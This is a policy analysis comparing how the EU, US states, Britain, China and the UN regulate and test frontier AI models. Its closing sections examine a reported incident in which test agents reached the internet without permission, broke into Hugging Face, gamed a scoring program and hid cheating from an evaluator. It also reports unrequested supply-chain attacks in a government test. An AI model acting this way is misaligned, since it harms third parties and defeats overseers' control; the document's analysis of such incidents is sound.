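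Whether the Commission should raise the threshold depends on which models it is meant to identify. Since the AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, an older model can stop qualifying as newer ones improve on it. This makes sense if society adapts, for example by repairing the software flaws that the older model could find. It makes less sense for biological weapons, because instructions for making a pathogen do not become harmless when a better model appears. Erben and colleagues chose to follow the most advanced models partly because a fixed level of ability becomes harder to track through compute as methods improve.

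The American states have scheduled reviews but left the decision to their legislatures. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. New York's new AI office will recommend any changes to the state's law in annual reports from 2028.

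### A rule for acting before there is proof

A threshold determines when duties begin, but a legislature must first decide whether the evidence justifies having any. Both international reports call this the evidence dilemma. A simple cost-benefit test favors acting early if the probability of harm, multiplied by the part of the loss that the rule would prevent, exceeds the cost of the rule.

Suppose two regulators read the same report and accept its estimate that a disaster costing €200 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening in the next ten years. (The figures are invented.) The first expects mandatory testing to prevent 30 percent of the loss, or €60 billion, at a cost of €300 million. The second could disagree in either of two ways.

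| Regulator | Loss avoided if the disaster would have happened | Expected benefit at 1 percent | Cost of the rule | Decision | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €60 billion | €600 million | €300 million | Act | 0.5 percent |
| Second, if it expects higher costs | €60 billion | €600 million | €1.5 billion | Wait | 2.5 percent |
| Second, if it expects the rule to prevent only 10 percent | €20 billion | €200 million | €300 million | Wait | 1.5 percent |

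The last column is the cost divided by the loss avoided. Each regulator should act once the probability is higher than this figure, so it shows how much proof each one needs. Better science about the danger would often not lead the two regulators to the same decision. If a new report narrowed the probability to between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, neither would change its decision. To agree, they would need evidence about what testing costs and how well it works, and there is still little experience of either with frontier models.

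If experts can say only that the probability is between 0.1 and 5 percent, even the first regulator could use the calculation to justify either decision. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, and many people would object to putting a price on human lives or would accept a higher cost to avoid an irreversible disaster. But applying the rule requires each regulator to state its assumptions, which makes it easier to compare the EU, the United States, China and Britain.

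### Who has to prove what

The EU's presumption requires little proof about the individual model. The best argument for it is that the developer knows far more about its model than any official does and can produce the evidence more cheaply. If the Commission had to prove danger first, a developer could benefit from not looking for it. A mistaken classification makes the provider carry out some unnecessary assessments, which it can try to end by rebutting the presumption, but a missed danger could do much more harm. The direct costs also look smaller to the EU because most leading developers are American, though European customers also lose out if companies delay a release. The argument weakens as the threshold ages, because the presumption then puts more harmless models under the strict rules.

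American states rely more on disclosure, which needs little proof because it costs little. If a disclosure rule cost €10 million and could avoid a €5 billion loss, a 0.2 percent chance of avoiding that loss would be enough to justify it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation "without freezing" a valuable technology. Colorado also moved toward disclosure in May 2026, when it replaced a general duty of reasonable care for high-risk systems with narrower transparency duties, according to Begum (2026) in *From US–EU Divergence To Global Approach In AI Governance*. But publishing a risk assessment doesn't make a model safer unless customers, investors or officials respond to it.

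The other part of the American approach is to act after harm, through courts and existing laws. Victims then have to prove what happened, but nobody has to estimate the probability of a future disaster, and companies pay only for harm they caused. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to take precautions, and it can choose the ones that suit its model. This works well for losses that money can repair and that the developer can afford. But a company with $200 million in revenue, which has lighter duties under the California and New York laws, could not pay for a billion-dollar accident, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains it less.

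China puts more of the burden before release, because it requires security assessments for some public generative AI services, regardless of how much compute the developer used. The best argument for this is that precautions are often harder to take after release, especially if a developer publishes its model for download. An assessment based on the service can also catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. Chinese officials count a threat to social stability as a loss, so they expect a larger benefit from assessments than a government that protects political speech would. The benefit also depends on the quality of the assessments. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compared more than 40 laws and guidance documents from several jurisdictions, including China's measures for generative AI, and found that rules on risk assessment often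 set out a detailed structure but give companies too little practical guidance on how to carry it out.

Britain has set no compute threshold and is still gathering evidence. It can defend waiting even if a rule passes the cost-benefit test, because waiting may avoid the cost of a useless rule. Suppose the first regulator's 30 percent estimate is an average that includes a 30 percent chance that testing prevents nothing, and that one year of research would settle the question. If the regulator acts now, its expected net benefit is €600 million minus €300 million, or €300 million. If it waits, it loses a tenth of the benefit but pays for the rule only in the 70 percent of cases in which testing works. Its expected net benefit is then €540 million minus €210 million, or €330 million, so it should wait.

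Britain can also expect a rule of its own to prevent less additional harm than it would if no other country had one. The largest developers already have to assess their models for the EU, and they are unlikely to train a separate model for British customers.

Both arguments depend on conditions that may not hold. The calculation spreads the danger evenly over ten years. If half of it fell in the first year, waiting would leave an expected net benefit of only €90 million, and the regulator should act at once. Relying on the EU is also risky for Britain, because the Commission could raise its threshold or accept a rebuttal without asking the British government.

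## Who tests the models and who can compel a company

Laws on frontier models depend on safety tests, and developers design most of these tests. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes this as an information asymmetry between companies and society. Government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds at which they hold a model back, with no standard evaluation or outside check. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess rigorously.

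A drug company pays for its own clinical trials, but a public agency sets the requirements, examines the data and can keep the drug off the market. A check can therefore be independent without the state running every test, as long as some body can see the evidence, understand it and overrule the company. In AI, few bodies can do all three. Britain's AI Security Institute has specialists but no legal power, and the EU's AI Office has that power but few specialists.

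How much a tester can learn also depends on the kind of access. Many outsiders can use a model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it questions and receive answers. They can observe what the model does but not why, which is a serious limit if the model detects tests and behaves better during them. A tester who has the model's weights, the numbers it consists of, can also study its internal activity. One method the Panel mentions is to train a small program on that activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Independent evaluators can check such a method on a closed model only if the company gives them deeper access.

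Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can test these models without permission. Disputes about access mainly concern closed models, which include most of the leading American ones.

### The EU's powers over developers

If the AI Office suspected that a coding model was switching off the programs that monitor it, the office would normally start by asking for documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the records a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The EU scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

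If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* of the AI Act also allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began. Officials can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for permission to inspect and change the system's state while using it. They can demand as much access as the company's own employees have. The provider may not hamper the evaluation with technical limits, such as a connection too slow for the tests. The Commission can also make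 the provider stop logging what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a company could learn which tests officials use and prepare its next model for them.

If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, the Commission can request safeguards. *Article 93* also allows the Commission to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it where necessary and appropriate. A provider may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The coding model's provider, for example, might promise to run it only in an isolated environment until the fault is fixed.

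Refusing a request can lead to a fine. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to comply with a requested measure, and denying access for an evaluation. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with worldwide turnover of up to €500 million, and 3 percent of turnover for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, or about 11 days of sales. The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the calculation on the preceding financial year, so if a company's sales have doubled since then, the maximum fine equals only five or six days of current sales. For a fast-growing developer, losing the European market would usually be a bigger threat than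 the fine.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. In ordinary proceedings, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly the whole file, including confidential documents that its own staff are not allowed to read.

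American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is little money for a leading developer.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

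The AI Office sent two sets of questions. One asked developers how they secure their models, use independent evaluators, and monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. These companies had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". That title can confuse readers because the AI Office also supervises some AI systems, not just models, and Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a simple request about those systems. For models, Article 91 obliges the provider to answer. If the AI Office sent the letters under that article, as Mondaq indicates, they were binding despite their title.

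OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, AWP reported on 9 October (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). Both companies replied, and on 6 November the AI Office sent them further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

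Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though some press accounts already called this an investigation. No model evaluation, corrective measure or fine under these powers is publicly known.

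The Commission may also face a legal challenge over models that are still being tested. The AI Act doesn't cover research before release, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't apply to models not yet on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources argued that such an escape could also show that risk assessment failed during internal research. If the courts rejected both arguments, the Commission could act on a finished product but not on a laboratory accident, even one that harmed a European company.

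Three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want faster enforcement. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they asked EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their computing power and test results. The second demand matters more at this stage. The Commission has good reasons to ask a company questions before evaluating its model, since the Act makes insufficient information one of the conditions for an evaluation. But officials who can't verify the answers may not notice that they are insufficient.

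### Testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute's agreements with developers let it test models before release, when the EU's powers are uncertain. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The Next Web reported one of the results in September. In a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they get from somebody else, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

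The developer's cooperation allowed the test to reveal more about the underlying model, because an outsider using the public version could not have switched off the safeguards. The results do not show how often the public version would behave this way, because its safeguards are on.

The institute had no power to delay Astra's release or make OpenAI improve its safeguards. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and the institute's figures became public on 28 September, though OpenAI may have known them earlier and improved its safeguards.

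The American institute, CAISSI, also depends on voluntary agreements, and no law requires a developer to change a model because of its findings.

### The dispute over British access

The weakness of voluntary agreements became clear on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, although American testers had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. Anthropic released the model only to approved partners because of security concerns, so the institute had particular reason to examine it.

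On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

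The US government wanted to make sure the models were secure before sharing them with other countries. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that the government had followed this order for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with Business Standard, which described a change in policy. But the institute's earlier test of Astra does not disprove the official's claim, because American officials could have reviewed that model first.

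On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models and would keep its access before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy. Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped by bringing ministers and technology executives together. This explains how the talks came about, but not why the American government changed its policy.

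It is also unclear how much access Britain regained. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and that the announcement did not list all the models under evaluation. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies the White House had reportedly asked to withhold models. He was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

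Britain relied on developers' goodwill to test their models, but the dispute showed that the developers' home government could also stop the tests. British policy had not fully accounted for this risk. A British law requiring tests before sale would give companies a stronger reason to cooperate, but it could not force the US government to let a model go abroad. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The United States has no general law on testing frontier models, yet in practice it had more control than any other government over who could examine them.

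### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Several American initiatives give private outsiders a larger role. A model evaluator usually measures what a model can do, while an auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own procedures and whether its records support its claims. An auditor might find that a company promised to repeat a test after each major update but skipped it twice.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028, whereas California's SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. Annual audits suit a company's procedures better than its individual models, because companies can release models more often than once a year. Anthropic, for example, launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. An auditor who arrived after a release could discover a missing test, but too late to prevent it. The law may still deter companies from skipping tests, since managers will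 know that someone will read the records.

California has chosen a registry of auditors. A registry can help companies and officials find auditors, but it does not by itself create demand for audits or guarantee their quality.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. If an auditor reports a serious fault, the company can decide whether to fix it. The accord could still have some effect, because a company that publicly promised an audit and then hid the result would embarrass itself before customers, investors and the White House.

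Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within a company. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed them on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could notice a problem during training, months before an annual auditor or an official examining a finished model. However, both companies made the promise voluntarily and could withdraw it. An evaluator who works alongside the developers may also come to share their view of which risks are acceptable.

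### China and the United Nations

China requires companies to carry out a security assessment of certain public AI services and file with the authorities before launch. The authorities can then intervene before the public uses the service, which the EU can do only in particular cases. But the duty applies only to public services in China, so it does less to control a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory.

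The UN has no access to models, and its Panel cannot ask a developer for weights or logs. The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who tests or checks | Access | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company first; the AI Office or its experts if necessary | Up to the level of the company's employees | Required safeguards, withdrawal from the market, fines |
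| UK AI Security Institute | Government scientists | Whatever the developer agrees to | Advice and publication |
| CAISSI | US government scientists | Whatever the developer agrees to | Advice; no legal duty to change the model |
| China's rules for certain public services | The company, with filing to the authorities | Depends on what the authorities require | The authorities can stop a launch |
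| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Auditors | Depends on the audit | Depends on how the state enforces the law |
| White House accord | External auditor | Depends on the company | No legal consequence |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists inside the company | Depends on the company | No legal consequence |
| UN Panel | Nobody | None | No action against a company |

### Who is able to judge a model

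The EU's powers rest on the assumption that public officials can judge a frontier model if the law gives them access. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that few governments, even in advanced economies, have the staff to do so. The AI Office has some help from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission can also appoint members of the EU scientific panel directly as evaluators.

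But the European Commission's independence rules reduce the number of other candidates. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, as well as any shared ownership, management or staff. The Code of Practice requires many providers to hire outside evaluators, so a specialist firm that tests a model for its developer may look too close to the industry to test one for the Commission. Such a contract does not automatically exclude the firm, and the Commission may have to accept some of these ties if it wants people with recent experience.

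Governments have their own interests too. British ministers want their country to become a centre for AI testing, the White House wants American companies to dominate the market, and Chinese officials also protect the political order. A government might hesitate to publish a finding that damages a company it regards as a national asset.

Developers are in the best position to find dangerous behaviour early because they have the weights, the training records and many of the leading specialists, and can test a model while it is still changing. But they lose money if a dangerous fault delays a release. Virkkunen told AWP that some companies are under competitive pressure and may sell products they haven't tested enough. She also suspected that the industry's warnings about its own models might be partly marketing. A company can therefore have a commercial reason both to exaggerate what its models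 can do and to play down the need for more tests.

A company can also give wrong information without meaning to. Virkkunen told ECO that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. This weakens the EU's procedure, which starts with questions to the company. It is also the best argument for the deeper access that the Commission has not yet publicly used, because evaluators with a company's logs might find an event that its managers had missed.

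Private auditors could avoid some of these problems. They can compare several developers, gain experience faster than a small public office, and work without waiting for a government budget. But if a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky securities issued by the banks that paid them.

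The conflict could be worse in AI because there are few clients. If the six companies that signed the White House accord made up the whole market and paid similar fees, an auditor that worked for all of them would lose a sixth of its income by offending one. Compulsory audits would not remove this pressure if companies could switch to a more lenient auditor the next year. A state could reduce it by choosing each company's auditor, paying the fee from a levy on all large developers, and forbidding the auditor to sell them other services. The state would need officials who can tell a good audit from a poor one, though probably fewer than if it ran all the tests itself.

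## One incident before several authorities

In July 2026, during an internal test, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Authorities in several places then had to work out whether their rules covered such an event, who should have reported it to them, and what kind of failure it was.

### From the first warnings to disclosure

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) says it had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to see the models' full abilities. The models had no permission to use the open internet but reached it anyway, and around 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems to look for help with the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

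Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. METR, which studies the abilities of AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and no human directed the individual steps.

The first signs had appeared about two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May. One of the company's teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how extensively the agents were communicating, and testing resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from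 the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A configuration error had connected those tests to the internet. Hardwareluxx reports that the models got in through weak passwords and unprotected services, whereas OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown software flaws.

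### The EU's definition and deadlines

Companies that sign the Code of Practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline depends on the harm, as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
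| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm and what the company is doing about it. The analysis of causes can come later, either in the updates, which are due at least every four weeks, or in the final report, which is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

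The Code takes its definition of a serious incident from Article 3(49) of the AI Act. Standard Intelligence's *Incident reporting* lists the harms in that article, which match the first, third and fourth rows of the table. The article does not list cybersecurity breaches. A company could therefore argue that copying some private data did not seriously harm property and so was not a serious incident under the Act. The Code's drafters clearly thought such breaches could qualify, because they set a deadline for reporting them.

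The EU AI Act has separate duties to report serious incidents for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. Reports on high-risk systems are due within 15, 10 or 2 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The Commission's draft guidance explains only the duty for high-risk systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

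If the five-day period applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to report, and it met that deadline. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that the Commission had received a notification (EFE, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). A week later, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before disclosing the incidents publicly (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

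However, the notification came more than a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face and about eight weeks after OpenAI's staff had noticed the forbidden internet access. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives it no reason to look harder for one. The Code does require companies to monitor for incidents, but it treats a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, only as background for a report on a real one. The AI Office would therefore probably not have heard about the events of May and June at the time, unless OpenAI had considered the agents' access to its own systems a serious breach.

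### Whether EU law reached an internal test

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first test of the AI Act's enforcement. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. But it is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to anything legislators excluded.

The dispute is over whether the Act's exclusion of research and testing before release still protects a company once its model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission thinks it does not. Hardwareluxx notes that the exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. This exception gives the Commission only a little support, because the Act uses "real-world conditions" for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside.

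The answer may also differ between the two main models. An internal research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so the exclusion for work done before a model's release fits it best. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI described only the research model as "pre-release". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI could hardly claim the exclusion for it.

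When OpenAI disclosed the attack, the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer, because its powers began twelve days later, on 2 August. At first the Commission praised its "good collaboration" with the company. By October it considered the information that the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Hardwareluxx summarises. The replies to its requests arrived on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). Uuk reports that the Office had by then discussed recent AI incidents with the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside organisations. By early December, more than four months after the disclosure, the Commission had not announced any infringement.

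Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in October that the AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that she called the Act a strong basis for dealing with such agents and also supported an international body to monitor AI safety. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she called cases in which developers could not control their own systems "very serious".

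Virkkunen is right that the Commission has strong powers over models on the EU market, including the power to inspect them, but the model that did most of the damage was not for sale. She also said that a system should stay off the market if its own company calls it very dangerous (quoted in Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik za скорошни кибератаки*). That rule would not have stopped OpenAI's research model from attacking Hugging Face, because the model was not on the market. The Act will be sufficient for such cases only if the courts accept the Commission's reading of the research exclusion or legislators narrow the exclusion.

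### The UN Panel's warning

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had no power to question OpenAI, but it published a thematic brief on 21 September. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* treats the attack as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of how humans might lose control of AI.

Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for this: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three came together in the summer of 2026. A misaligned goal conflicts with what the people in charge intended. Here, OpenAI wanted to measure its models, but many agents were trying to satisfy the scoring program by any available means.

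The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and it gives no probability or date for one. It notes that people stopped this attack, but says this does not prove they could stop more capable agents. In line with its mandate, it makes no recommendations, but it describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures.

The brief also argues that the problem for governments is moving from models to agents. A model produces outputs, while an agent uses a model to take many steps with tools, passwords and network connections. In OpenAI's case, agents from separate test runs pooled their discoveries, so testing one agent alone would have underestimated what they could do together. Most laws on frontier AI still classify a model by the computation used to train it, which doesn't measure what the model can access or how many copies run at once.

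The Panel relied on statements by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research, but had no independent account of the whole period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The Panel's brief covers May to July, so much of its evidence on the early warnings came from OpenAI, which had missed them.

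### The United States

US federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents, and the voluntary White House accord of 29 September did not create one. Even so, two federal inquiries concern OpenAI.

An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. The inquiry includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The FTC usually asks whether a company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. That question applies only indirectly to this event, because the main victim was another company and OpenAI says its customers' data were unaffected. Still, customers may have relied on a developer's promises about safety, and the FTC could compare those promises with how the company ran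 its tests.

The other inquiry is about the attack itself. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over it in September, according to Axios. A Senate investigation can uncover documents and lead to hearings, but it cannot impose fines. It may matter most if it leads Congress to enact the reporting requirement that federal law lacks.

California already has such a duty. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

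- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

No one is known to have been injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was probably far below the law's billion-dollar limit, so only the fourth kind could apply. That kind excludes tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI invited the agents to hack in its test, but not to deceive the company, and the UN Panel says they cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI might reply that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased, but that would be hard to reconcile with its own description of the event as a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents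 are now possible.

Large developers must also regularly send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement fits what happened at OpenAI better than most product rules do. But incident reports and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only anonymised annual reports, starting in 2027.

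New York's 72-hour deadline was not yet in force in July, and like the EU's, it depends on the company noticing an incident.

### Britain and Australia

Britain has no law requiring frontier developers to report such an incident, but its AI Security Institute had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, complex cyber operations. OpenAI cited this finding in its July announcement. The attack suggested that this ability extended to real systems.

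The institute's planned voluntary standards for monitoring models are relevant because OpenAI had monitors for many of its training runs but did not use them in the July tests. The government's plans for the Manchester Compact and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill are also relevant to such incidents. The bill would require a British water company to tell the government if agents attacked it, but would not require the agents' developer to do so.

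Requiring victims to report an attack works only if they notice it. In a related case involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government learned of the incident only months later. By then it was too late to limit the damage as it happened, and technical records that would help an investigation may no longer exist. If the developer had been required to report the incident, the government could have learned of it sooner, but only if the developer knew what its agents had done.

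The Medicare case also raises a sovereignty question, because the system belonged to a public service. A state may object to foreign software entering its systems even if nobody loses data. International law is of limited help, because states disagree on whether a digital intrusion that causes no damage violates sovereignty, and a private company's acts do not normally count as acts of its home country. Australia would therefore have a stronger basis for demanding answers from the company than from the company's government.

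| Authority | Duty on the developer to report the Hugging Face attack | Response | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Five days under the Code, if EU law covers the test | Requests for information | Risk management by the developer |
| UN Panel | None | Thematic brief | Loss of control |
| FTC | None | Industry-wide inquiry that began earlier | Consumer protection |
| US Senate | None | Investigation by one senator | Accountability to Congress |
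| California | 15 days, if the deception clause applies | Not public | Catastrophic risk |
| Britain | None | Draft standards and a diplomatic proposal | Human control and national security |

### Security lapse or misaligned training

The remedy depends partly on what an authority believes caused the attack. If it was a security lapse, developers need better isolation, monitoring and procedures for handling warnings, much as banks and power companies do. If OpenAI's training methods taught the agents to cheat, stronger barriers would not fix that, and a more capable agent might get past them.

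Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, considers such cases engineering failures. Much of the evidence supports him. OpenAI missed early warnings and ran the test without monitors that it already used elsewhere. It later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved its monitors with hindsight. Anthropic's three cases fit LeCun's view even better, since they began with a configuration error.

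OpenAI's own analysis also points to training. One training run that helped produce the research model rewarded complex attempts to cheat, and these became more common during the run. The test then gave the agents no good way to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack came from those 198. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

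The agents' written reasoning makes it harder to describe the attack as an accident. In July, a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. The records OpenAI published in August show that some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued. Others refused to take part. The same training therefore did not always produce the same behaviour, and a few good test results cannot prove a model safe.

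OpenAI also revised its account of the agents' aim. It first said they were looking for solutions to the test. It later found that most of them already had an answer that the scoring program would accept, but continued because they wrongly believed the program would also check how they had found it. An authority that relied on the July account alone would have misunderstood part of the cause, which supports the Code's separation of a quick first report from a later analysis.

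The two accounts are compatible, because training a model is also engineering. LeCun's term is misleading only if it suggests that ordinary network security would be enough. The UN Panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected security practices, but it considers current training methods the more serious concern. This case gives less support to the Panel's argument about a future loss of control, since people stopped the agents and the company could isolate the research model.

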